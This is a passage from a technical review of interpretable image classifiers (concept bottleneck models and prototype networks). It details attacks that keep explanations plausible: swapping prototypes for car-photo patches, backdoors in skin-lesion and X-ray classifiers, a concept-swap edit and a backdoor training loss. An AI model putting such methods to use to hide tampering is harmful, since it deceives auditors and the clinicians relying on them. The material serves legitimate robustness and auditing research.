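| Saralajew and colleagues (2026) | ResNet-18 | the species | joint | 72.6% |
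| Saralajew and colleagues (2026) | ResNet-18 | the photograph | joint | 58.2% |
| Yan and colleagues (2026) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | the photograph | joint | 57.1% |
| Yan and colleagues (2026) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | the photograph | sequential | 79.7% |

The lower figures don't mean the method has got worse. Many researchers now use a small encoder so they can train many variants and compare them fairly. Park also trained on 4,796 photographs and kept 1,198 for validation, whereas Koh and colleagues retrained their final models on both sets.

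The ranking of the training schemes has partly held up. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a species accuracy of 70.8% on the birds for a joint model with soft concept scores and 63.9% for an independent one. A black-box network trained only on the classes got 91.9%, so the bottleneck reduced accuracy far more than in 2020. The gap was much smaller on a collection of animal photographs, where the joint model got 87.6% and the black box 89.3%. The paper's four standard bird models, which combined joint or independent training with soft or hard concept scores, all had a concept accuracy of 95.6%, even though their species accuracy differed by up to seven points.

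Galliamov and colleagues then added a penalty on how much information the concept scores carry about the image, which raised the joint model's accuracy on the birds to 72.7%. The penalty also made corrections more dependable. Over a series of corrections, the penalised models' accuracy rose steadily, while the ordinary soft joint model's accuracy dipped partway through.

Sequential training can also do well. A strictly sequential model in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reached 73.75% accuracy on the bird dataset with all 112 concepts and 72.09% with only 16. Since the class loss did not train its concept layer, those 16 scores must already have contained most of the useful information.

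In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-level labels matched what annotators recorded for each photograph on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that described every photograph exactly as its annotator did would therefore score about 82% for concept accuracy on the species-level labels. Scoring 95% or more requires some recognition of the species, so the very low concept errors from 2020 are weaker evidence of good concept detection than they appear.

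When Saralajew and colleagues trained the same joint model on the per-photograph labels, concept accuracy fell from 94.8% to 80.2%, and species accuracy also fell. They also trained classifiers on the true per-photograph labels alone, without images, and the best identified only 37.5% of the birds. That isn't a strict upper limit, because the labels are noisy and a graded score can record more than a yes or no. But a model that identifies 58% of the birds is clearly using more than the recorded concepts.

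Their most direct test of joint training used an encoder in which each feature depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. They trained one version on the concepts alone and another on the concepts and classes together, then fitted a linear classifier to each version's frozen concept scores. Joint training raised the classifier's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. This is the conflict from the gradient formula on a large scale, and it occurred with species-level labels, so such labels don't reliably prevent it.

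Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, used the same large CLIP encoder in all their models and per-photograph labels for the birds. On the birds, sequential training beat joint training by more than 22 points, the reverse of the 2020 result. Each scheme was more accurate on four of the eight datasets. Joint training therefore has no general advantage in accuracy, and a developer who cares what the scores mean has a good reason to try sequential training first.

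One concept bottleneck model trains the concept and class parts jointly, then freezes the concept part and refits the class layer alone. It reached 86.0% accuracy on bird classification, compared with 84.4% for a linear classifier fitted directly to the encoder's features. The model also trains on annotations that mark where each concept appears in the image, but these don't explain its accuracy, since a version without them reached 86.2%. Fine-tuning the last block of the encoder mattered much more, and accuracy fell to 75.5% without it.

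A species accuracy of 86% doesn't imply good concept scores. Yan and colleagues measured how well each score ranks photographs that have the concept above those that don't, using mean average precision, for which 100% is perfect. Their model got 32.1% on the birds, the best of the concept models they tested. Noisy labels must account for some of the low result, but individual concept scores are still much less reliable than the species accuracy suggests.

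Some recent methods change the concept loss. The ordinary loss handles wrong labels badly. If a model correctly gives a concept 0.95 but the label is 0, the gradient is 0.95, close to its maximum, so training pushes the model strongly away from a correct prediction. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a different loss and compares the two losses' gradients with and without label noise. Over 100 training steps, noise distorted the new loss's gradient less, especially early in training and when the noise level was 30% rather than 10%.

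*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* instead adds a third loss for each concept, which penalises the difference between the concept's internal value and a value predicted from the concept label alone. Two birds with black wings then get nearly the same internal value for "black wing", so that value can carry little other information about the species.

Many newer models label concepts automatically, and training them on these concepts does not have to reduce accuracy. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding a concept-based loss consistently improved class accuracy over training on the class loss alone.

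But Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a serious problem in many models of this kind. If the concept layer and class layer are both linear, with nothing between them, their two weight matrices multiply into one:

$$h(g(z)) = V(Wz + b) + a = (VW)\,z + (Vb + a)$$

Here *a* stands for the class layer's biases. The result is an ordinary linear classifier on the encoder's features, and the concept names may not affect it. Models of this kind exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class image dataset whether the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

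The same algebra applies to Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, which pass concept logits directly to a linear class layer. The 112-unit layer limits what the combined matrix can express, but their standard network had the same limit and lost almost no accuracy. In these models, only the concept loss makes each score correspond to its named concept, and in joint training the strength of this effect depends on λ.

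## How prototype networks work and how they were manipulated

Each score in a prototype network measures how closely a patch of the input image resembles a patch of a training image. The network has no concept labels, so no concept loss can define what each score means, and the viewer has to work out what the two patches have in common.

### Scoring resemblance in ProtoPNet

Most prototype networks build on ProtoPNet. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it on the same bird photographs that most concept bottleneck researchers use. Its encoder f outputs a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors instead of a single vector for the whole image, and each vector describes roughly one patch of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length, learned during training. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species.

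The middle layer g compares every prototype with all 49 patches and keeps the best match:

$$g_j(z) = \max_i \, \log \frac{\|z_i - q_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z_i - q_j\|^2 + \kappa}$$

Here z_i is the feature vector at position i, q_j is prototype j, and κ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high if at least one patch lies close to the prototype in feature space. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.95 for a prototype of that species' head (a squared distance of about 0.02) and 1.45 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head (about 0.31).

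The class layer h multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up. Training starts with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class, and later pushes the negative weights towards zero. The score for "red-bellied woodpecker" is then mostly a weighted sum of similarity scores for red-bellied woodpecker prototypes, such as 6.50 for the head and 4.39 for the wing in one photograph.

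The training loss adds two terms to the class loss. The first pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of that image's class, and the second pushes all of the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. Both terms use only the class labels, so neither depends on whether two patches look alike to a person.

On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same encoder, and sometimes more accurate. Its accuracy with ResNet-34 was 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary network, and with VGG-19 it was 78.0%, compared with 75.1%.

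### Projection onto real image patches

Training can leave a prototype anywhere in feature space, including at points that don't correspond to any image. Projection moves each prototype of class k to the nearest feature vector from a training image of that class:

$$q_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z' \in Z_k} \|z' - q_j\|$$

The set Z_k contains the feature vectors of every patch in every training image of class k. ProtoPNet can display the prototype as a piece of a real photograph by drawing the smallest rectangle around the 5% of pixels that respond most strongly to it. Chen and colleagues then refit the class layer while keeping the encoder and prototypes fixed.

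They also prove that projection can't change a confident, correct prediction if the prototypes move little enough. The condition compares how far each prototype moves with its distance from the nearest patch of the test image, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much movement is allowed. With m prototypes per class, the correct class's score then falls by at most

$$\Delta = m \log\bigl((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\bigr)$$

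and every other class's score rises by at most the same amount. For ten prototypes, Δ is between 6.9 and 8.1, so the guarantee covers photographs on which the correct class leads by about 14 to 16 points. The proof uses only distances in feature space. It would hold equally well if the nearest vector came from a photograph of something other than a bird.

### Similar to the network or similar to a person

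Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that ProtoPNet can give high similarity scores to patches that don't look similar to people, and can fail to give high scores to patches that do.

In the "head on stomach" experiment, the researchers started with a correctly classified photograph in which, for example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head. They used the pixel gradient to alter the photograph slightly so that the same prototype matched the stomach even better. They changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to see, and the predicted species stayed the same. On 200 photographs per network, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary other place and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0%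 with ResNet-34.

Their other experiment used JPEG compression instead of carefully computed noise. They heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. People barely notice the compression, but the network learned to use it. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2% on test photographs compressed in the same pattern and 44.8% on the originals. The explanations still showed matching pieces of birds and gave the viewer no useful sign that compression mattered.

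This result is more worrying in practice because anyone who collects images from several sources could cause the same problem by accident. For example, one hospital might supply most of the scans for a disease, and its scanner might leave a faint pattern on them. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are often useful, but they warn that flaws will be much harder to spot in medical images than in pictures of birds.

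One remedy, adversarial training, cut the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Another remedy, compressing a random half of the training images, reduced accuracy much less. The resulting accuracy was 76.3% on original photographs and 74.7% on the compressed test set, and the similarity scores were more stable, though not entirely so.

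### PIP-Net has nothing to project

*PIP-Net* addresses this gap between the two kinds of similarity, which Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) suspect comes from training prototypes on class labels alone. In their clip-art example, children are happy if the picture contains the sun or a dog. A network built on the assumption that pictures of one class share prototypes may learn a single prototype for the sun and the dog, although they look nothing alike.

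PIP-Net therefore starts by learning prototypes without class labels. It takes two randomly altered copies of a photograph that a person would still consider similar, and learns to assign each patch to the same prototype in both. If a and b are the assignment probabilities for one patch in the two copies, the loss is −log(a · b). With two prototypes, assignments of (0.9, 0.1) in both copies give a loss of 0.20, and switching one copy to (0.1, 0.9) raises it to 1.71. Another loss term requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch, since otherwise the network could assign every patch to the same prototype. Training then adds the class loss and keeps both of these terms.

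At each position in the image, the encoder outputs one number per possible prototype, or 768 with the ConvNeXt encoder. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, ideally close to 1 for one prototype and close to 0 for the rest. The middle layer then takes each prototype's highest probability anywhere in the image as its score. A score of 0.9 means that some patch almost certainly belongs to that prototype.

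As *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) notes, PIP-Net has no separate prototype layer. Each prototype is one of the encoder's output channels, so there is no stored vector to project onto a real patch. After training, the developer illustrates each prototype with the training patches that score highest on it. The model doesn't use these pictures to make predictions.

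PIP-Net's class layer has no negative weights, and over 99% of its weights are zero. On the birds, PIP-Net with ConvNeXt was 84.3% accurate and used 495 prototypes, about four of which counted towards the predicted species in a typical photograph. To check whether each prototype represented one thing, Nauta and colleagues took its ten best-matching patches and measured how often they contained the same labelled body part. This "purity" averaged 0.93 for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt, 0.65 for PIP-Net with ResNet and 0.46 for ProtoPNet. PIP-Net's prototypes therefore correspond to visible parts much better than ProtoPNet's, at least on ordinary photographs, but much of the gain depends on the encoder.

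### ProtoViT and cosine similarity

*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProtoViT, which keeps stored prototypes and projection but uses a vision transformer as the encoder. The transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each one, mixing in information from all the others. It also computes one vector for the whole image, which ProtoViT subtracts from each patch's vector.

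Each prototype consists of up to four vectors, so that it can follow a part such as a wing as it bends or turns. ProtoViT compares them with the image's patches by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(z_i, q) = \frac{z_i \cdot q}{\|z_i\| \, \|q\|}$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, ignoring their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1, and (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. ProtoViT finds the prototype vector and image patch that are most similar, sets both aside, and repeats this for the prototype's remaining vectors, searching only patches next to the last match. The similarity score is the sum of the four cosines, so it ranges from −4 to 4. If training has dropped some of a prototype's vectors because they didn't fit with the others, ProtoViT rescales the sum to the same range.

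Ma and colleagues consider projection essential. Without it, they argue, a prototype is an arbitrary point in feature space, and showing the nearest training patches doesn't help because even the nearest one may be far away. They say an earlier transformer design, ProtoPFormer, lacked projection because its developers found that it reduced accuracy. With its best encoder, a transformer called CaiT, ProtoViT was 85.8% accurate on the birds, compared with 84.0% for CaiT alone.

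But a nearby vector from a real image may still come from an image that has nothing to do with the task.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes of trained ProtoViT bird classifiers with pieces of car photographs. They first tried using the car photographs in the projection step during training. ProtoViT projects each prototype onto images of its own class, so they assigned the photographs to bird species at random. This lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

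Their better method, prototype substitution, starts from a trained bird classifier. It runs 8,144 car photographs through the encoder, finds the piece of a photograph that best matches each prototype, and replaces the prototype with that piece's features. Refitting the class layer on bird photographs then corrects for some of the change in the similarity scores. They did the same with 2,044 photographs of birds from 13 groups missing from the training collection, such as magpies, vultures and king penguins. The table gives average accuracy on the original 200 species over five runs.

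| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from unseen birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With CaiT, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, and cars worked as well as unfamiliar birds. The car collection may have helped because the search could draw on about four times as many photographs. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest of the three networks, was much harder to manipulate and lost 6.7 points with the cars.

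Some of the replacements look almost reasonable. A prototype for black wings became a black car door, and one for a bird's dark head became a dim car window. When the manipulated DeiT-Small model identified a least auklet, the most important evidence was the resemblance between the bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading too much into these pairs. A viewer who looks for a similarity between two patches will usually find one, including when both patches show birds.

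The explanation is still literally true after the substitution, because the network does compute a high similarity between the eye and the headlight and uses it to predict the species. But viewers would be wrong to assume that the picture indicates what the network has learned to recognise. The same classifier can be nearly as accurate with car pictures in its explanations as with bird pictures, so good accuracy and plausible pictures together are weak evidence that it recognises birds by their parts.

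It is less clear how much of the accuracy comes from similarity and how much from the refitted class layer. That layer receives 2,000 scores, and even badly chosen prototypes could give it plenty of information about the image. Baniecki and Biecek say that the two influences need to be disentangled. A test with random vectors as prototypes would help. If the refitted classifier still did well, the closeness of the car patches would matter less than it seems.

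The car version of the attack is easy to notice once an auditor looks at enough of the pictures. The version with unseen birds would be harder to catch, because the auditor would see small patches of real birds and have to realise that they came from the wrong species. Both versions require control of the finished model. PIP-Net is safe from this particular method because it has no stored prototypes to replace.

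### Backdoors in medical classifiers

Baniecki and Biecek therefore tested PIP-Net differently, by planting backdoors in models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They used three encoders on each task. In the skin data, they counted ordinary moles as benign and all other categories, including pre-cancerous lesions, as malignant.

One version of the attack used a trigger that changed the predicted class but kept the explanation close to the original model's, while the other version changed both. The attack success rate is the percentage of images with a trigger for which the prediction changed.

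| | Skin lesions | Bone X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation kept: attack success rate | 82–91% | 75–84% |
| Explanation kept: loss of accuracy | 0.1–4.8 points | 2.4–5.3 points |
| Explanation changed: attack success rate | 89–97% | 78–96% |
| Explanation changed: loss of accuracy | 0–1.2 points | 0.4–6.4 points |

The ranges cover the three encoders, of which ConvNeXt was the easiest to attack on both tasks. On skin lesions, the attacker could change the prediction for 97% of images by adding a trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 87.6%, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. ConvNeXt also gave PIP-Net its purest prototypes on the bird images. Although the tasks differ, prototypes that match visible parts in clean photographs evidently don't make a network hard to tamper with.

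Looking through all of the model's prototypes doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the developer illustrates them with patches from ordinary images, none of which contain the trigger. An auditor would need to see the explanation for an image with the trigger, and even then the pictures might look normal. The attack sometimes failed, and in some of those cases the explanation highlighted the trigger as a reason for the prediction.

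Baniecki and Biecek measured how far the features behind the explanation had moved from those of the original model. When the manipulation was designed to keep the explanation, the distance was on average only 1.3 times as large for images with a trigger as for images without one. When it was designed to change the explanation, the ratio was 26. They also showed individual examples but didn't ask dermatologists or radiologists to look for the manipulation. A doctor who knows what a malignant lesion looks like might reject the prediction without finding anything odd in the highlighted patches.

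Another PIP-Net safeguard, the ability to decline to answer when an image is unfamiliar, also did poorly in medical models. The class layer only adds up positive evidence, so an unfamiliar image should score near zero for every class. When Nauta and colleagues set a PIP-Net trained on cats and dogs to accept 95% of pet photographs, it accepted only 0.9% of car photographs. But Baniecki and Biecek's medical models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as skin lesions or X-rays, even under more favourable thresholds, and never declined to answer.

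They conclude that prototypes can help people visualise and question a network's reasoning, but don't justify trusting that network more than an ordinary one in high-stakes decisions. That conclusion seems right for the networks they tested. Their results are weaker evidence that prototype networks are unusually vulnerable, since they acknowledge that the backdoor method could be adapted to any architecture. The substitution attack is specific to prototypes, but they demonstrated it only on ProtoViT.

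### Repairs

Researchers have proposed fixes for several weaknesses of prototype networks. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), an early example, measures how much different visual characteristics contribute to a similarity score, so that the explanation can tell viewers why two patches match as well as show them the pictures. This could help with the car prototypes, many of which seem to match birds by colour. Baniecki and Biecek also point to a newer design that processes colour separately from other features.

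Another weakness is that pixels outside the highlighted patch may affect its score. In a deep encoder, each feature vector can depend on the entire image, so a "head" score might respond to the background. Researchers test this by altering only the pixels outside the patch. *ProtoQuant* (2026) describes three measures: how far the highlighted patch moves, how much the similarity score falls, and how many prototypes of other classes overtake it. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the similarity score fell by 23.7% for ProtoPNet and 2.9% for ProtoViT. The two networks used different encoders, so the prototype design may not explain the whole difference, and Ma and colleagues say that ProtoViT isn't completely immune.

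*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) removes this dependence by cutting the bird into parts and encoding each one in isolation, so the features of a shoulder can no longer contain information from the rest of the photograph. The model used six parts, with one prototype for each part of each species. Of the five training parts nearest to each prototype, 99.2% came from the prototype's own species. But this figure covers only training images of birds, and a piece of a car might still land just as close to the prototype.

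Several methods aim to make each prototype represent one thing. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses automatic image segmentation to separate an object into regions before comparing them with prototypes. Its explanations cover large parts of the object, but its own results indicate that individual prototypes still represent several parts or characteristics. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) argues that users often can't tell what a PIP-Net prototype means, and splits inconsistent prototypes with the users' help. Zhu, Fan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, address a related problem, which is that many prototypes repeat the same feature. This redundancy matters for manipulation because an explanation is harder for a person to check when its evidence is spread over many near-copies.

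*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) uses abductive explanations, which are sets of facts that guarantee the prediction whatever the remaining facts are. A display of the three best-matching prototypes usually gives no such guarantee, because scores it leaves out could have changed the result. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to networks that measure similarity by something other than distance. Abductive explanations would make it harder to hide a change in scores that the display leaves out, but they wouldn't help if the scores no longer measure what the pictures suggest, as with the car prototypes.

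Researchers have also made progress in defending against small changes to the input. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) applied adversarial training to a version of ProtoPNet for sound recordings. This raised a combined score for the stability of predictions and prototypes under a strong attack from 0.27 to 0.65, where higher is better. The training also improved the network's performance on recordings unlike its training data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy on bird photographs. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses Lipschitz constraints for the same purpose. These limit how much a given change in the input can change a network's output.

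None of these methods directly addresses an attacker who retrains the model. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that ProtoPDebug, a tool that lets people correct a network's prototypes, might serve as a defence. But people can only correct prototypes that look wrong, so the tool would probably work better against prototypes that show car doors than against a backdoor that leaves the explanation almost unchanged.

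## Why concept labels are thought to block manipulation

Baniecki and Biecek argue for concept bottleneck models in two short passages of a paper mostly about attacking prototype networks. Their strongest claim is that these models "cannot be fooled" by a version of the substitution attack because they are trained more strictly. They hedge most of their other claims with words like "intuitively" and "potentially".

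Concept bottleneck models are thought to resist manipulation for several reasons. They have no projection step that an attacker could use to bring in features from car photographs. Labels fix what each concept score should mean, and a person can compare a named concept with the image, which should make a backdoor easier to spot than it is from PIP-Net's highlighted patches. A limited list of concepts allows fewer shortcuts, which are features that happen to predict the class in the training data, and any shortcut that remains will have a name. The model doesn't need the self-supervised stage that teaches PIP-Net which patches look alike. Finally, the developer can set the model's sparsity in advance, which may avoid the near-duplicate evidence found in prototype networks.

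Baniecki and Biecek ran no experiment on a concept bottleneck model, so they are arguing only from its design. Their phrase "cannot be fooled" applies to one attack. When their paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2025, they knew of no backdoor attack on these models and asked for research on the question. Other researchers have since published some.

### No stored prototypes to replace

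The claim about projection is correct. ProtoViT's normal training copies its prototypes from real images, so an attacker only has to supply different images. In a concept bottleneck model, the corresponding parameters are the rows of the weight matrix W, which training sets by gradient descent on the concept labels, without copying them from images.

But PIP-Net, a prototype network, has no projection step either, and Baniecki and Biecek still planted backdoors in it. Because only some prototype networks are trained with projection, its absence doesn't distinguish concept bottleneck models from prototype networks, though it does rule out one attack.

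An attacker who holds the finished model can also edit W directly, whatever procedure produced it. The useful question is whether anyone would notice.

### Swapping two concepts

Suppose the three-concept bird model from earlier is given a clear photograph of a crow. An attacker swaps the rows of W, and the biases, that compute "black wing" and "red breast", then swaps the matching weights in the class layer but leaves the names on the display in place.

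| | Probability before | Crow, cardinal weights before | Probability after | Crow, cardinal weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 0.95 | +2, −1 | 0.05 | −2, +3 |
| Red breast | 0.05 | −2, +3 | 0.95 | +2, −1 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.20 | −1, +1 | 0.20 | −1, +1 |
| **Crow score (bias +1)** | **2.60** | | **2.60** | |
| **Cardinal score (bias 0)** | **−0.60** | | **−0.60** | |

The model gives crow 96% both times, but after the swap it reports a red breast and no black wing. The same holds for every possible image. Let Π be the matrix that exchanges two entries of a list, and let V and a be the class layer's weights and biases. Then

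$$V\Pi\,\sigma\bigl(\Pi(Wz+b)\bigr) + a = V\Pi\Pi\,\sigma(Wz+b) + a = V\sigma(Wz+b) + a$$

The first step works because the sigmoid acts on each entry separately, and the second because exchanging two entries twice puts them back.

A test of concept accuracy can detect this swap, but a test of class accuracy can't, because the class predictions don't change. On the crow photograph, the loss for "red breast" rises from 0.05 to 3.0, so honest training would push the scores back towards matching their names. An auditor with labelled test images would find that the "red breast" score is high for crows and low for cardinals. A prototype network allows no equivalent test, because nobody recorded what its prototype number 488 should match. The best argument for concept labels seems to be that they give an auditor something to measure errors against.

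The auditor has to look at each concept separately. Suppose the model tracked both concepts perfectly before the swap, and their labels differ on 40% of the test photographs. After the swap, each score is wrong on 40% of them, but the average error over 112 concepts rises by only 0.7 percentage points. If the two concepts are each present in 5% of photographs and never occur together, the average rises by less than 0.2 points. The average concept error of Koh and colleagues' independent and sequential models varied by about that much between training runs. Each swapped score would miss every photograph that has its labeled concept, so a per-concept measure of missed cases would reveal the swap.

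Some newer measures would not detect a swap. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "purity" score, which takes the gap between the best-matching and second-best-matching concept scores for each true concept. This helps find concepts that the model has mixed together. But the match can be anywhere in the concept layer, regardless of the names, so a swap leaves the purity score unchanged.

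Models can also learn mismatched concepts without an attacker. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that classify accurately from low-quality concepts. It derives conditions under which training must recover both the right concepts and the right class layer. In its experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions.

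*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives an example in which a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model could reverse the scores, giving even digits 1 and odd digits 0, and still be right on every training pair if its class layer subtracted the first score from the second. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it would output −1, as the faulty model in the example does.

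Concept labels would correct the two digit scores here, but not the class layer. Even with correct digit scores, subtracting the second from the first fits all the training pairs. Concept accuracy therefore measures only the encoder and concept layer, so an auditor also has to examine the class layer's weights.

### What a concept accuracy test can miss

A backdoored model's concept accuracy can look normal if none of the test images contains the trigger, just as inspecting PIP-Net's prototypes failed to reveal its backdoor. Koh and colleagues describe the ideal as perfect concept accuracy on all possible inputs, and caution that a skewed validation set can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations. An attacker can exploit this gap by choosing a trigger that the test set doesn't contain.

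The "strict training regime" is also only strict for a developer who follows it. Someone who can retrain the model can choose a different loss, for example

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{\text{ordinary}} \Bigl[L_{\text{class}}(y) + \lambda \sum_j L_j(c_j)\Bigr] + \sum_{\text{triggered}} \Bigl[L_{\text{class}}(y') + \lambda \sum_j L_j(c'_j)\Bigr]$$

Here y′ is the class the attacker wants, and c′ lists the concepts the attacker wants the model to display. The first sum keeps the model's class and concept predictions accurate on ordinary images. The second uses concept labels to train the backdoor.

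The bottleneck still limits the attacker, who must change at least one concept score to switch the prediction from cardinal to crow. The simplest choice of c′ is a full description of a crow. The model would then report black wings on a red bird, the kind of contradiction that Baniecki and Biecek expect a person to notice.

This assumes that the scores ordinarily describe the bird in the photograph, and there is good evidence that many don't. *SUB* (2025) tested concept models on synthetic bird images that replaced one attribute of a species with another. Human annotators recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time. The models had concept accuracies of up to 96.7% on ordinary test photographs, but even the best detected the new attribute only 45.7% of the time.

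Alshami and colleagues ran the same test on six models, five of which had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96% on ordinary bird photographs. The six models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of images. Most concepts are absent from most training photographs, which could bias the models towards "absent" and explain some of the misses. But this bias can't be the whole explanation, because the models also still reported the removed attribute in 39% to 50% of images. Both papers suggest that the models recognise the species and then report its usual attributes.

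Alshami and colleagues also used heat maps to measure how much of the evidence for a concept came from the right part of the bird. The share was 26% to 40% with Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, and 53% to 68% with a variant of it. Although the figures depend on the method, a score labelled "black wing" can pass an ordinary accuracy test while depending heavily on other parts of the picture. Someone who compares that label with the wing may therefore be checking something the model barely used.

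### Shortcuts, with and without names

Koh and colleagues tested whether models relied on shortcuts, using a dataset they call TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, giving every species its own randomly chosen category of place. For example, all the black-billed cuckoos in the training set might appear on forest paths. They reshuffled the places in the test set, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops. A model that had learned to identify species from the background would misidentify the birds.

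| | Species error, ordinary birds | Species error, reshuffled backgrounds | Concept error, reshuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The bottleneck models did better by 13 to 14.5 percentage points, although all of them had done worse than the standard network on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to species sharing concepts. In the training set, each species has one type of background, so a network can identify the species from the background alone. But many species have black wings, and each appears against a different type of background, so no single background predicts black wings well, while the wings themselves look much the same everywhere.

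Sharing concepts across species makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it. The concept labels describe the species, so in the training set the background still determines every one of them. A network could learn all the places that go with black wings, though it would have to learn many places instead of one. This may partly explain why the bottleneck models still got about half the birds wrong. They also got nearly eight concepts wrong per bird, about twice as many as on ordinary photographs.

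Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. Whether concepts help depends on which ones the developer chooses and how the test images differ from the training images. For instance, a concept that belonged to only one species would be as closely tied to the background as the species itself.

TravelingBirds is also evidence against the idea that the remaining shortcuts will have names. "Forest path" wasn't on the list of concepts, so the background could affect the prediction only by changing the scores for concepts like "black wing". A user reading those scores would see mistakes about the bird but nothing about the background.

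A shortcut on the concept list would have a name. With "forest path" as a concept, a user could see its score counting towards "cuckoo" and set it to zero, or the developer could drop the concept and retrain the model. That would be an advantage over a prototype network, whose user would have to work out from a set of patches that the path was the problem. But the developer has to think of the shortcut, or let an automatic method propose it, before training the model.

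### Learned similarity and the number of concepts

In their attack, Baniecki and Biecek reused the loss that rewards matching prototype assignments in PIP-Net's self-supervised stage. They used it to pull the explanation for an image with a trigger towards the original model's explanation for the same image without the trigger. A weight of 4 on this term produced the disguised backdoor, while a weight of 0 left the explanation free to change. The original concept bottleneck model has no such term in its loss, but an attacker who is already changing the loss can add one.

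Many newer concept models also depend on learned similarity. Scores from CLIP are cosine similarities, much like ProtoViT's. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, note that these similarities may only range from about 0.1 to 0.3 for a given concept, so they rescale them to make them readable. There is no concept label to compare the score with. Baniecki and Biecek suggest automatic concept generation and labelling as a target for attack, so their argument is about models trained on human labels.

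Concept models also have a smaller advantage in sparsity than their concept counts suggest. Koh and colleagues' bird models improve on ProtoViT's 2,000 prototypes by having only 112 concepts, but their linear class layer can use all 112 for every species, whereas PIP-Net used only about four prototypes per predicted species. Bénard and colleagues cite a concept model that has about 50 concepts per class on a dataset with only ten classes, although the recommended number is around five.

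Their own model keeps a few concepts per class and displays a prime implicant, which is an abductive explanation with no unnecessary concepts. As with prototypes, this would make it harder to hide changes in scores that the display leaves out, but a person would still have to notice that a displayed concept was wrong.

### Do people notice wrong concepts?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how people judge prototype explanations. Each study showed 50 online workers bird photographs with a model's explanation but no species names. In one task, participants saw a single prediction and said whether they thought it was correct. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, they accepted 66.0% and 62.8%, so its explanations barely helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

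In another task, the participants saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was right. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. Their ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06).

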